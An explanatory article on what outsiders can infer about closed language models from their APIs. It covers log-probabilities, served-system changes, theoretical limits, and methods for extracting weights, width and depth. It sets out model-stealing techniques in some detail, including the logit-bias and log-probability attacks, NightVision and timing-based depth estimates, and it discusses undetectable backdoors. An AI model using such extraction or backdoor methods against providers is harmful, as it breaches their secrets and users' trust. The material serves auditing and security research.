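# Inferring properties of API-only language models from their behaviour

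## What an API shows and what it hides

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Its output depends on its architecture (the layout of its layers) and its weights (the billions of numbers set by training). Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and inspect these open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead sell access to their main models through an API (application programming interface), an internet address where a customer's program sends text and gets text back. The weights of such a closed model stay on the provider's machines, and the developer usually keeps its size, architecture and training data private as well.

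Outsiders can still learn a good deal about closed models, though how much depends on what the API returns for each request. This is easiest to see by following one request through.

### From prompt to answer

The network takes numbers as input, so software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Raschka (2026), the prompt "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374.

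A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, which output a list of *d* numbers for the position where the next token will go. This list is the hidden state, **h**, and its length *d* is the hidden dimension, or width, of the network. A final matrix **W**, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state into a vector **z** of scores called logits, one for each possible next token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write this step as **z** = **Wh**. Outsiders can measure the width because the vocabulary is much larger than *d*.

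Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log-probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
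|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 4 | 0.844 | −0.17 | 0.980 | 0.629 |
| Munich | 2 | 0.114 | −2.17 | 0.018 | 0.231 |
| Bonn | 1 | 0.042 | −3.17 | 0.002 | 0.140 |

The log-probability (often "logprob") is the natural logarithm of the probability. The log-probabilities in the table differ from one another by exactly as much as the logits do, because at temperature 1 the softmax subtracts the same amount, here 4.17, from every logit. An outsider who sees the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to one unknown constant, which makes log-probabilities far more useful than the text.

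Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so a user who sees "Berlin" sees the result of a single draw. Over 10,000 draws at temperature 1, "Berlin" would come up about 8,440 times. The system appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next one until the answer is complete, and converts the tokens back into text.

### Levels of access

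An outsider who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. In the example, 1,000 requests would give an estimate of about 84% for "Berlin", give or take one percentage point. A token with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those 1,000 requests.

Some APIs also return the log-probability of the drawn token, so one request gives the −0.17 directly. Others return the top-k log-probabilities, which are the values for the *k* most likely tokens, whichever token was drawn. With *k* = 2, the outsider would learn the values for both Berlin and Munich. By contrast, someone with the full weights can read every logit and every hidden state in every layer, and can alter part of the network to see how the answer changes.

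Two other channels, response time and logit bias, are independent of this scale. Any user can measure response time, and Ellis and colleagues point out that a provider cannot easily hide it. Logit bias is a setting that lets the user add a number to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. In 2024 two research groups used it, together with returned log-probabilities, to recover the width of closed models. Major providers have since removed or restricted the setting, which Ellis and colleagues suggest may have been a response to this work.

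By 2025, only a minority of API endpoints returned log-probabilities. An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves a named model, so a popular open-weight model has many. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. Fireworks AI and Azure returned them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8, and the other providers for the top 20.

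### What the main closed APIs return in late 2026

For their strongest models, the large American developers now offer less than that.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still lists fields for the log-probabilities of the output and of the leading alternatives, but whether a developer can use them depends on the model. Current models generate working text before the answer, which OpenAI calls reasoning and returns in encrypted form. A setting named reasoning effort controls how much of it they generate. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop temperature and log-probabilities from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but anyone who uses it to get log-probabilities is studying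 the model with its reasoning switched off, which is not how most customers use it.

Anthropic runs a compatibility layer for programs written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, logit bias or a fixed random seed, and the log-probability field in the reply is always empty. Developers also can't vary the temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models, because any value below 1 produces an error and the layer caps higher values at 1. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the model's reasoning, which the company calls thinking, but leaves the field empty unless the developer asks for it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic bills customers for thinking tokens even when it withholds their text.

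Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on its cloud platform, but later dropped them from newer models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, which announced the feature, described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models, in a post titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model also ignores any custom temperature.

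This limits which models published methods can be used on. Ellis and colleagues designed theirs for an API that returns one log-probability per token, which they consider the minimum consistent with modern APIs, and they set the temperature to 2. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's compatibility layer offers log-probabilities or a temperature of 2. Outsiders studying these models have to work from the text, token counts and response times.

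### The served system

The system that answers an API request consists of the model's weights and the instructions, settings, filters, routing, software and hardware around them. Changing anything around the weights can change the answers, even if the developer's trained weights stay the same.

The simplest case is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text. Chauvin and colleagues recount three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's model on the platform X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An outsider who compared Grok's answers before and after would have seen its behaviour change, but would have been wrong to attribute the change to retraining.

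Routing determines which model a request reaches. Sometimes the requested name is just an alias. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol. Routing can also substitute a different model. In October 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so programs switched models without any change to their code. Both companies document these arrangements publicly, but a provider could route requests in the same way without disclosing it.

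Filters act on the request or the answer. While GPT-5.6 is generating a reply, OpenAI runs classifiers, smaller programs that look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and these can block the reply or delay it for several seconds. Such a delay is unrelated to the size of the network, so anyone who infers size from timing has to rule it out. Claude Fable 5.2 also has classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an option to retry declined requests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so a customer who uses it can receive answers from different networks.

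The same weights can also give different answers depending on how long the model spends on hidden reasoning. Anthropic sets the default effort level to medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so differences between the two at their defaults may partly reflect the settings rather than the models.

A watermark may also affect how the API samples tokens. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 support a watermark in their text, including text sent through the API. In Raschka's account of how this works, a secret key and the last few tokens produce scores that make some candidate tokens more likely to be drawn, which leaves a statistical pattern that someone with the key can detect. The method of counting answers over many identical requests assumes independent draws from the softmax, and such a watermark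 may break that assumption.

A provider can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding shifts the logits slightly, which sometimes changes the answer. Chauvin and colleagues warn that some providers might quietly serve quantised versions to cut costs.

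Hardware and software have smaller effects on the output. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities fluctuated around an average, with no sign that the model had changed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. A small difference between two replies is therefore weak evidence of anything. A large and lasting difference shows that something in the served system has changed, but not which part. This was true of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in deployed endpoints.

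### How the weights came about

Several of the things outsiders want to know concern a model's history and build, and these need a few more terms.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning for one narrow task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, produces a task-specific fine-tuned model. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses to them, across many kinds of task. It produces the instruction-tuned generalists that the big API providers sell. Because fine-tuning starts from existing weights, a great many models can share one pretrained ancestor.

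In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small component inside the network sends each token through only a few of them. This is separate from routing requests between models. The model's total number of weights is therefore much larger than the number active for any one token. Response time tends to follow the active number because those are the weights the chips have to compute with, so an estimate of a closed model's size needs to specify whether it refers to total or active weights.

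### What outsiders ask, and why

An outsider may put five different questions to an endpoint:

1. Which model is this?
2. How large is it?
3. Which earlier model is it descended from?
4. How does it behave when the input changes?
5. What computation inside the network produces its answers?

People often confuse different questions about an API-only model, and an answer to one may not help answer another. For example, a test may establish beyond reasonable doubt that an endpoint serves a particular open-weight model without showing how that model does arithmetic. Questions about how a model computes its outputs are the hardest to answer from outside, because different internal procedures can produce the same text.

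Customers mostly care about a model's identity. They do not want a model they have built a product on to suddenly behave differently, or a small model to be served when they are paying for a large one. Chauvin and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attacker or insider could substitute a version with a hidden backdoor. Researchers need to know a model's identity because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed under the same name.

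Size matters because, together with width and depth, it determines how much a model costs to run and how capable it is. Developers therefore treat it as a trade secret, and Ellis and colleagues note that developers also have an interest in knowing how much leaks out. Descent matters to anyone who suspects that a "new" model is someone else's work under another name, and to forensic investigators trying to identify the model behind an unknown API.

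Nearly all of this matters to regulators. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators typically assess a system once and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model. Even if it does, the assessment covers only the inputs that were tested. Whether a model that passed will also behave well on untested inputs depends on how it responds to changes in its input, and ultimately on what it computes.

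## What input and output can determine in theory

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, studied how much a machine's behaviour reveals about its insides. His paper, "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines", covers devices that an experimenter can operate but not open. Such a device has a finite number of internal states. Each input changes the state or leaves it unchanged, and the experimenter sees only an output that depends on the state.

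### Moore's sealed machines

A sealed box has one button and one lamp. The lamp is off at the start, and each press toggles it. At least three different machines could be inside.

| Machine | Number of states | How it works | Lamp after presses 1 to 4 | Lamp after press 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Switches between an "off" state and an "on" state | on, off, on, off | on |
| B | 4 | Moves round a ring of four states, with the lamp on in the second and fourth | on, off, on, off | on |
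| C | 1,001 | Counts presses and stops counting at 1,000, with the lamp on when the count is odd | on, off, on, off | off |

A and B are behaviourally equivalent, which means that any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No experiment can tell them apart, even though B has two states in which the lamp is off and A has only one. Moore proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, each family of equivalent machines has a single smallest member, apart from the names of its states. A is the smallest member of this family. An experimenter can learn at most which family the machine belongs to.

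An experimenter who stops after 1,000 presses cannot detect that machine C behaves differently from A. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give exactly the same results but differ from the first in a longer experiment. So a finite experiment on a completely unknown machine cannot even identify its family.

If the experimenter knows in advance that the box has at most four states, four presses are enough to show that the lamp will always alternate. The experimenter has seen the lamp at five moments (once before the first press and once after each press), so the machine must have been in the same state at two of them, and from there it can only repeat itself. Since the lamp alternated the whole time, it will keep alternating forever. This rules out C, but the box could still contain either A or B.

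### Different weights, one function

Neural networks have the same ambiguity. Many of them use a simple function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take three tiny networks with one input, *x*:

$$2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)\qquad 6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$$

At *x* = 2 all three give 12, and at *x* = −1 all three give 0. They agree at every *x*, because each equals 6*x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise. Queries can reveal that the two weights multiply to 6, but not what the weights are.

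*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes two symmetries that every ReLU network has. One is the scaling in this example. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The other is permutation, since the order of the neurons within a layer makes no difference. A layer of 256 neurons has more than 10<sup>506</sup> possible orders. Some networks have further ambiguities. For example, if a neuron is always inactive when a particular neuron in the next layer is active, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output.

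Language models are transformers, which also use attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention usually has several "heads" working in parallel, each with its own weights. Suppose two heads attend to the same tokens in the same way and add multiples of the same vector to the output. Their sum is the same whether each contributes half or one contributes 90% and the other 10%. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove that queries cannot in general identify the weights of multi-head attention.

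The ambiguity grows when the API returns less information. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that if a classifier returns only its top label, its owner could double every logit or add the same amount to all of them without any user noticing.

Most of these symmetries do not matter for studying how a network works. A copy with its neurons in a different order goes through the same steps as the original, so an outsider would need to recover the weights only up to scaling and permutation. The difference between machines A and B matters more, because they go through different states to reach the same outputs.

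### Recovering weights from queries

For some networks, outsiders can get that far. The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

$$f(x,y)=2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+y-6)$$

The output is zero wherever 3*x* + *y* is below 6. Beyond the line 3*x* + *y* = 6, it rises by 6 for each unit of *x* and by 2 for each unit of *y*. Someone who can query the function at any point can find this line by searching for where the slope changes. The line's position and the ratio of the slopes, 3 to 1, give the neuron's incoming weights and offset up to a common factor.

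A network with many neurons has many creases, and those from the first layer are straight. Rolnick and Körding proved that a crease from a later layer bends exactly where it crosses one from an earlier layer, and the size of the bend gives the weight that connects the two neurons. Queries can therefore determine the architecture and weights of a fully connected ReLU network up to scaling and permutation. The theorem requires that the creases of connected neurons cross and that the network computes a different linear function on each side of a crease. It also excludes a vanishingly small set of networks. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

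Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the task as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. In less than an hour, with about 3 million queries, they extracted a network of 100,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. But the running time of their attack grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this growth to polynomial and applied the improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented an attack that needs only the predicted label, for ReLU networks with up to 100,000 parameters.

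Attention took longer to work out, although a single head is fairly easy to recover. Bhattamishra and colleagues begin with inputs of one token, which receives all the attention, so the output directly reveals one set of weights. With two tokens, the output shows how the head divides its attention between them. Undoing the softmax then gives one linear equation in the remaining weights, and an attacker who collects enough equations can solve for all of them. The number of queries grows with the square of the width, reaching about 17 million for a width of 4,096. If the head works in a smaller space of 128 dimensions, as is common, a refined version of the method needs roughly 32 times fewer queries, ignoring constant factors.

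Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block (one layer's attention and the feed-forward network that follows it) in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). They first sent inputs whose last token was all zeros, which made every head weight its tokens equally and revealed the heads' combined effect. They then recovered the feed-forward network, separated the individual heads, and adjusted all the estimates together until they fit the observed outputs. Extracting their largest block, which had just over a million parameters, took less than one query for every two parameters. On new inputs, the copy's output was off by less than 1% when the target ran in a 16-bit format, and by about two parts in 10<sup>15</sup> at 64 bits. This is consistent with the impossibility result for multi-head attention, because that proof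 uses heads with identical attention weights, while Zheng and colleagues assume that the heads respond differently.

### Which assumptions fail for a commercial model

An outsider cannot use these attacks to recover the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the attacks assume access that commercial APIs do not offer.

| | Attack on ReLU networks (2020) | Attack on a transformer block (2026) | Leading closed language models |
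|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known | Known | Mostly private |
| Input | Any real numbers | Any token vectors up to a maximum length | Text, as tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Output | One number at full precision | The whole output vector for the last token | Generated text |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit | 64-bit down to 16-bit | Set by the provider, with small fluctuations |
| Largest target | 100,480 parameters | 1,049,088 parameters in one block | Size undisclosed, many blocks |

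Some of these barriers have become weaker. Carlini and colleagues considered ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack, but the transformer attack also works with SwiGLU, a smooth alternative. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* described the existing polynomial-time attacks as dependent on high-precision arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks. Zheng and colleagues have now shown that 16-bit precision can be enough, at least for one synthetic block.

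The restriction to discrete inputs seems to be the hardest obstacle. Even the attack that uses only labels depends on changing the input in tiny steps until the label flips. A customer of a language model can replace "cat" with "dog" but cannot send something 1% of the way between them, so they cannot approach a crease gradually and measure it. Noise is a further obstacle. Rolnick and Körding say that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method, and a commercial model's log-probabilities can fluctuate on their own, as those of GPT-4.1 did.

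Text also carries little information. As Biswas and colleagues note, a label chosen from *K* possibilities carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits, which is under 17 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Specifying 70 billion arbitrary 16-bit weights takes 1.12 trillion bits, or at least 67 billion such tokens. Real weights are not arbitrary, so recovering a model might take fewer tokens, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

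These obstacles apply to known methods, and nobody has proved that better methods are impossible. Outsiders can already recover a model's width from APIs that return log-probabilities, because the outputs have a low-rank structure.

### What a finite test can show

An outsider who cannot recover a model's weights can still test it on many prompts, but good test results do not show that the network has been recovered. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small classifiers and compared them with the originals on 5,000 held-out inputs. Agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.92%, so the best copy disagreed with its original on four inputs. When the researchers stopped using the true weights to help determine the signs of the recovered weights, they got more signs wrong, but the final predictions still agreed closely.

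Statistics can say how much a clean test is worth. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts and a tester draws *n* prompts independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model answers 3,000 prompts with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail 100,000 times a day and be consistent with this result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts, also without a failure.

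The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester drew from. Finding no failures on English trivia questions gives no bound for legal questions in Swahili. The prompts also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 templates and fills each one in 30 ways, the test has 3,000 prompts, but the model may fail on either all versions of a template or none. In that case the test is equivalent to only 100 independent prompts, and the bound rises to about 3%.

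### Behaviour that queries cannot find

Random testing is bad at finding behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts. If only one of them triggers the behaviour, random guessing will almost certainly miss it. A cleverer search might find it, perhaps by following small hints in the model's other answers, if the model gives any.

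Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the holder of a secret key can trigger, which is extremely hard to detect. Using queries alone, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the clean one. This holds even if the tester can query both versions, though someone testing a closed model normally has no clean version to compare it with.

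The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The same researchers showed that, for two restricted kinds of network, even someone who can inspect all the weights cannot detect the backdoor, if we further assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

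The 0.1% bound remains correct for a model with such a backdoor, since ordinary prompts almost never trigger it, but the bound gives no protection against someone who holds the key and chooses the prompt. No amount of querying can rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled developer, though testers may well find a cruder one. The theorem is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors.

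### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that even observing every answer a model would ever give would not settle what kind of process produces them. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed length of time. Their machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next line from the list. It would converse as well as a person for that length of time, but the programmers would have done all the thinking when they wrote the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

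Block's argument against the view that intelligence consists in behaviour alone needs only a machine that is possible in principle. He accepted that the machine might be impossible in practice. If every token of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries after 80 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Storage limits matter a great deal to someone studying a real API, though. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a conversation can be good evidence against a lookup table if we assume a reasonable limit on the machine's storage. For example, there are about 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers to add. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has 1.12 trillion bits of storage, so even at one bit per answer it could store the sums for only about one pair in 10<sup>28</sup>. If a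 tester picks ten pairs at random and the model adds all of them correctly, it did not look the answers up.

Correct answers to new addition problems can rule out pure memorisation, but they leave many other methods possible. The model might add column by column and carry, or it might estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digits separately. Separately trained networks can behave alike but differ internally. The served system might also have passed the sum to a calculator, in which case the correct answers would be weak evidence about the network's own arithmetic.

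The argument against the table also relied on a limit on storage, which did not come from the model's answers. Any inference from behaviour to a machine's insides needs some such assumption about which machines are possible. For closed language models, researchers usually assume that the model is a transformer built and trained much like the open-weight models they can inspect. This is plausible, but text alone cannot confirm it, and an estimate that relies on the assumption can be badly wrong if the closed model has an unusual design.

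## Network width and depth from probabilities and timing

Outsiders can measure a closed model's width more reliably than any other part of its architecture, because width limits the ways in which the outputs can vary. Depth is harder to measure because it affects response time, which also depends on the provider's hardware and software.

### Why outputs reveal the width

Since **z** = **Wh**, a model's logits are always a mixture of the *d* columns of **W**, and the prompt only changes the proportions. Take a vocabulary of four tokens (Berlin, Munich, Bonn and Hamburg) and a width of 2:

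$$\mathbf{W}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0, 1 | −0.63, −1.63, −2.63, −1.63 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 | −1.92, −0.92, −0.92, −2.92 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 4, 3, 1, 1 | −0.38, −1.38, −3.38, −3.38 |

The third hidden state is twice the first plus the second, and the same holds for the logits. Someone who knew the first two rows and the third prompt's logits for Berlin and Munich could calculate its other two logits. However many prompts we add, these lists of four logits vary in only two independent directions, although lists of four numbers can vary in four.

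Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. If an outsider collects logit vectors from one prompt after another, their rank (the number of independent directions) normally rises by one each time until it reaches 4,096, and then stops. The outsider needs the values for more than *d* tokens, but not for the whole vocabulary.

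Log-probabilities can span one more dimension than logits. In the table, twice the first row of log-probabilities plus the second is about 2.8 less than the third for every token, because the softmax subtracts a different constant for each prompt. Matching the third row therefore requires adding a multiple of the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), so the log-probabilities span three dimensions, or *d* + 1. Subtracting each row's average removes the constant and reduces the number of dimensions to two.

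Real outputs also contain rounding errors, which make every new vector look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of the collected data, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Directions that come from the hidden state have large singular values and those that come from rounding have tiny ones, so the width is the number of singular values before the sudden drop.

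### Measurements on OpenAI's models in 2024

The two groups that measured the width of closed models in 2024 both used OpenAI's API, which then let users add a bias to chosen tokens' logits and returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. A large bias lifts a chosen token into the top five, so the API returns its log-probability, which the user can correct for the known bias. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the log-probability of every possible next token for a prompt.

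Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the method on six open-weight models. They got the width right to within one for five of them, including 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden states barely vary in the remaining 11 directions, and rounding at ordinary precision hides that variation. The method measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers chose.

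With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five closed models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of measuring the width |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. This confirmation is unusually strong evidence because outsiders can rarely check a claim about a closed model against the truth.

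Carlini and colleagues also recovered all of **W** for ada ($4) and babbage ($12), up to an unknown linear transformation. They saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those contain non-linear steps. But they could tell that both models scale their hidden states with LayerNorm, a common method, before applying **W**. LayerNorm removes one direction of variation, and that direction was missing from both models' outputs.

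Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from a version released in January 2024, and put the cost of the method at under $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless guessed a width of 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only increase the measured width. For example, if 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

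A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, suggests 4,608 instead, with about even odds. That number is 9 × 512, which suits Nvidia's A100 chip because the chip has 108 processing units, also a multiple of 9. 4,608 also seems to fit the measurement better, since it lies inside the observed range, while 4,096 would be possible only if about one output in twelve was faulty. OpenAI's confirmation does not settle which number is right, because it concerned an unpublished number and different versions of the model.

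Either width would be typical of a model with about 7 billion parameters, but width is a poor guide to total size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open-weight models that Ellis and colleagues later studied, both have a width of 2,048, but the Qwen model has about 25 times as many parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and gpt-3.5-turbo may have been one too.

### How providers responded

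The blog post that accompanied the first paper, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the measurement more expensive but still possible. Anthropic's models were not exposed because its API had never offered logit bias.

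In June 2025, OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). An outsider can use these two features to recover any other token's log-probability by finding the smallest bias that makes that token the most likely.

An API that lets users set logit biases leaks information about the logits even if it returns only text. Carlini and colleagues showed that the tokens a model picks under different biases reveal the differences between logits. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) also recovered the constant that the softmax normally hides, because the rounding error in adding a bias depends on how large the logit is. They extracted the final matrix of a small model of width 64 from tokens alone, again up to a linear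 transformation. Their method assumes that the logits stay the same when a user repeats a request, which commercial services do not guarantee.

A provider could also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's final matrix and fed them random noise, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The noise was too small to affect the model's predictions much. A measured width is therefore good evidence of the true width, but weaker if the provider has a reason to disguise its model.

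### Width from one log-probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method that works without logit bias. Each request returns the log-probability of the drawn token, which fills one cell in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The outsider cannot choose the column. Most cells stay empty, but the calculation requires a complete table.

NightVision solves this by discarding prompts and tokens until every remaining token has come up at least once under every remaining prompt. These tokens form the "common set", which must contain more tokens than the width. NightVision searches for prompts that make the next token hard to predict, typically short strings of random characters from scripts such as Braille and Hebrew. An ordinary prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" would be useless, because the model would answer "Berlin" almost every time.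 In one example, the 100 most likely tokens shared 68% of the probability, and raising the temperature to 2 reduced this to 14%.

Filling the table still takes many requests. At the largest budget, Ellis and colleagues drew a million tokens for each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion requests. At 40 tokens per request, most of them from the system prompt, that is about 800 billion tokens.

NightVision then multiplies the table by its transpose and computes the eigenvalues of the result, which are the squares of the table's singular values. In theory, at most *d* + 1 of them come from the model and the rest from rounding. The 2024 method showed a sharp drop at the right position, but NightVision's eigenvalues decline smoothly, so the software finds a lower and an upper limit, picks the point of sharpest curvature between them, and rounds up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, the limits were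 3,585 and 4,730, and the point was within a few positions of the true width, 4,096.

Llama 3.1 8B has the same width, but its limits were 1,655 and 3,077, both far too low. The budget was probably too small to distinguish all the directions from noise. An outsider studying a closed model would not know the true width, and could easily conclude from such limits that the network is narrower than it is.

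Ellis and colleagues fixed their settings on seven development models and then tested the method on 32 others, with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, while the worst estimates for ordinary models were off by 49% to 64%.

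An error of 23% on a width of 4,096 is more than 900, so a typical NightVision estimate could not show whether gpt-3.5-turbo's width was 4,096 or 4,608. Useful estimates took between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> tokens per model. The median was about 400 billion, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have. Ellis and colleagues think a more efficient method may exist.

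### Depth from response time

NightVision estimates depth, the number of layers, from how long a model takes to read a long prompt. Before it can produce its first token, a transformer has to process the entire prompt, a stage known as prefill. In each layer, attention compares every token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The work per comparison grows with the width. For long prompts, this gives

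$$T\approx \beta L\ell^2 d+\alpha$$

where *T* is the response time, *L* the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* the width. The constant β reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed delay. An outsider estimates both constants from reference models of known width and depth, then solves for the unknown *L*.

Suppose the reference models give β = 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds, and the target has an estimated width of 4,096. It takes 0.393 seconds longer to respond to 20,000 tokens than to 10,000. The fixed delay cancels out, which leaves

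$$L=\frac{0.393}{10^{-14}\times 4096\times(20{,}000^2-10{,}000^2)}\approx 32$$

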